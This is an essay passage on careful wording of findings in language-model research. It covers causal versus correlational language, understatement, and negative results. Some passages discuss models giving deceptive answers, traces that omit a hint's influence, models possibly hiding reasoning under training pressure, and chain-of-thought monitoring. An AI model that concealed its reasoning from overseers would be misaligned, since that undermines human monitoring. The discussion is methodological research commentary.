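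Softer wording may even make a study look better. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) asked 142 people, mostly academic psychologists, to rate invented studies described in either causal or statistical language. They rated the statistical versions 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher for design and analysis, and at least as high for their support of policy recommendations.

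This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 55 participants met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The researchers excluded most of the others for not recognizing that only one of the two abstracts they had read used explicitly causal language. But 53 people thought both did, which suggests many readers take statistical wording as causal anyway.

A paper on language models can describe its findings accurately and still give advice that its evidence doesn't support. Suppose researchers find that a feature is more active when a model gives deceptive answers. If they recommend using the feature to detect deception, they need the association to hold in new situations, but the feature does not have to cause the deception. If they recommend suppressing the feature to make the model honest, they need evidence that suppressing it reduces deception. Calling the feature "associated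 with" deception is accurate in both cases, but in the second it would conceal the missing evidence.

Researchers can state their question separately from their finding, as in "We ask whether the model uses a carry signal. So far we have shown that the signal is decodable." This makes the causal aim clear without claiming that the study has achieved it.

Strong wording can also be a harmless convention. Researchers may write "the circuit" to refer to the one they found, just as a biologist may write "the gene" after introducing one of many. Joshi and colleagues concede that their coding cannot distinguish this use from a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the paper being coded says elsewhere that others may exist. A regulator or journalist may not know the convention, even if specialists do. Writing "a circuit" at the first mention is an easy way to remove the ambiguity.

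### Claiming too little

Under Wang's rule, a paper should make the strongest claim the evidence warrants, so claiming too little also breaks it. Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT used grammatical number by removing it from the activations. If they had written only that the activations "correlate with" number, readers would have thought they had only run a probe. Someone might then have repeated the work or dismissed a well-supported result.

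Claiming too little can also be a safety problem. If researchers report that chains of thought are "just text", a developer may stop reading them. Barez and colleagues are among the strongest critics of treating chains of thought as explanations, but they still recommend using them for monitoring, because a chain of thought can reveal signs of bad intentions even if it omits much of the model's computation.

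Findings about failures also go out of date. A rate measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet applies to one model from early 2025, so "language models do not mention hints" is too broad even if the measurement was perfect. Papers should name the model in the abstract and use the past tense for results from models that newer ones have replaced.

### Wording a negative finding

Negative results are easy to overclaim because a failed test sounds like proof of absence.

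| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe fails | "A linear probe did not find X at layer 8" | "The model does not represent X" |
| Ablation has no effect | "Removing these heads did not change accuracy" | "These heads play no role" |
| Altering a written step leaves the answer unchanged | "The answer did not depend on this step in our test" | "The reasoning is decorative" |
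| The trace omits a hint that changed the answer | "The trace did not mention the hint" | "The model hid its reasoning" |
| The model fails some reworded problems | "Accuracy fell when we changed the wording" | "The model cannot reason" |

As Lin and Liu note, an ablation may have no effect because the information is spread over many components. A paper should therefore state which components the researchers removed, what they replaced them with and how small an effect the test could have detected.

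"Did not mention the hint" is narrower than "hid its reasoning". It concerns one influence rather than all the reasoning, and it does not imply that the model could have reported the hint but withheld it. To support "hid", researchers would need evidence that information about the hint was available as the model wrote the trace and that something, such as training that penalised mentioning the hint, led the model to leave it out.

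Papers should also describe frequencies accurately. Barez and colleagues write that models in the hint study by Chen and colleagues "almost never admitted the hint's influence", but the models mentioned the hint at rates of 25% and 39%, so "usually did not mention the hint" would be more accurate. Even a high rate would not justify calling the traces faithful.

Researchers also should not word a finding about a model's explanation as a claim about its ability. If a model copied the correct perimeter from a hint, they would have to remove the hint and ask again before writing that the model cannot calculate the perimeter.
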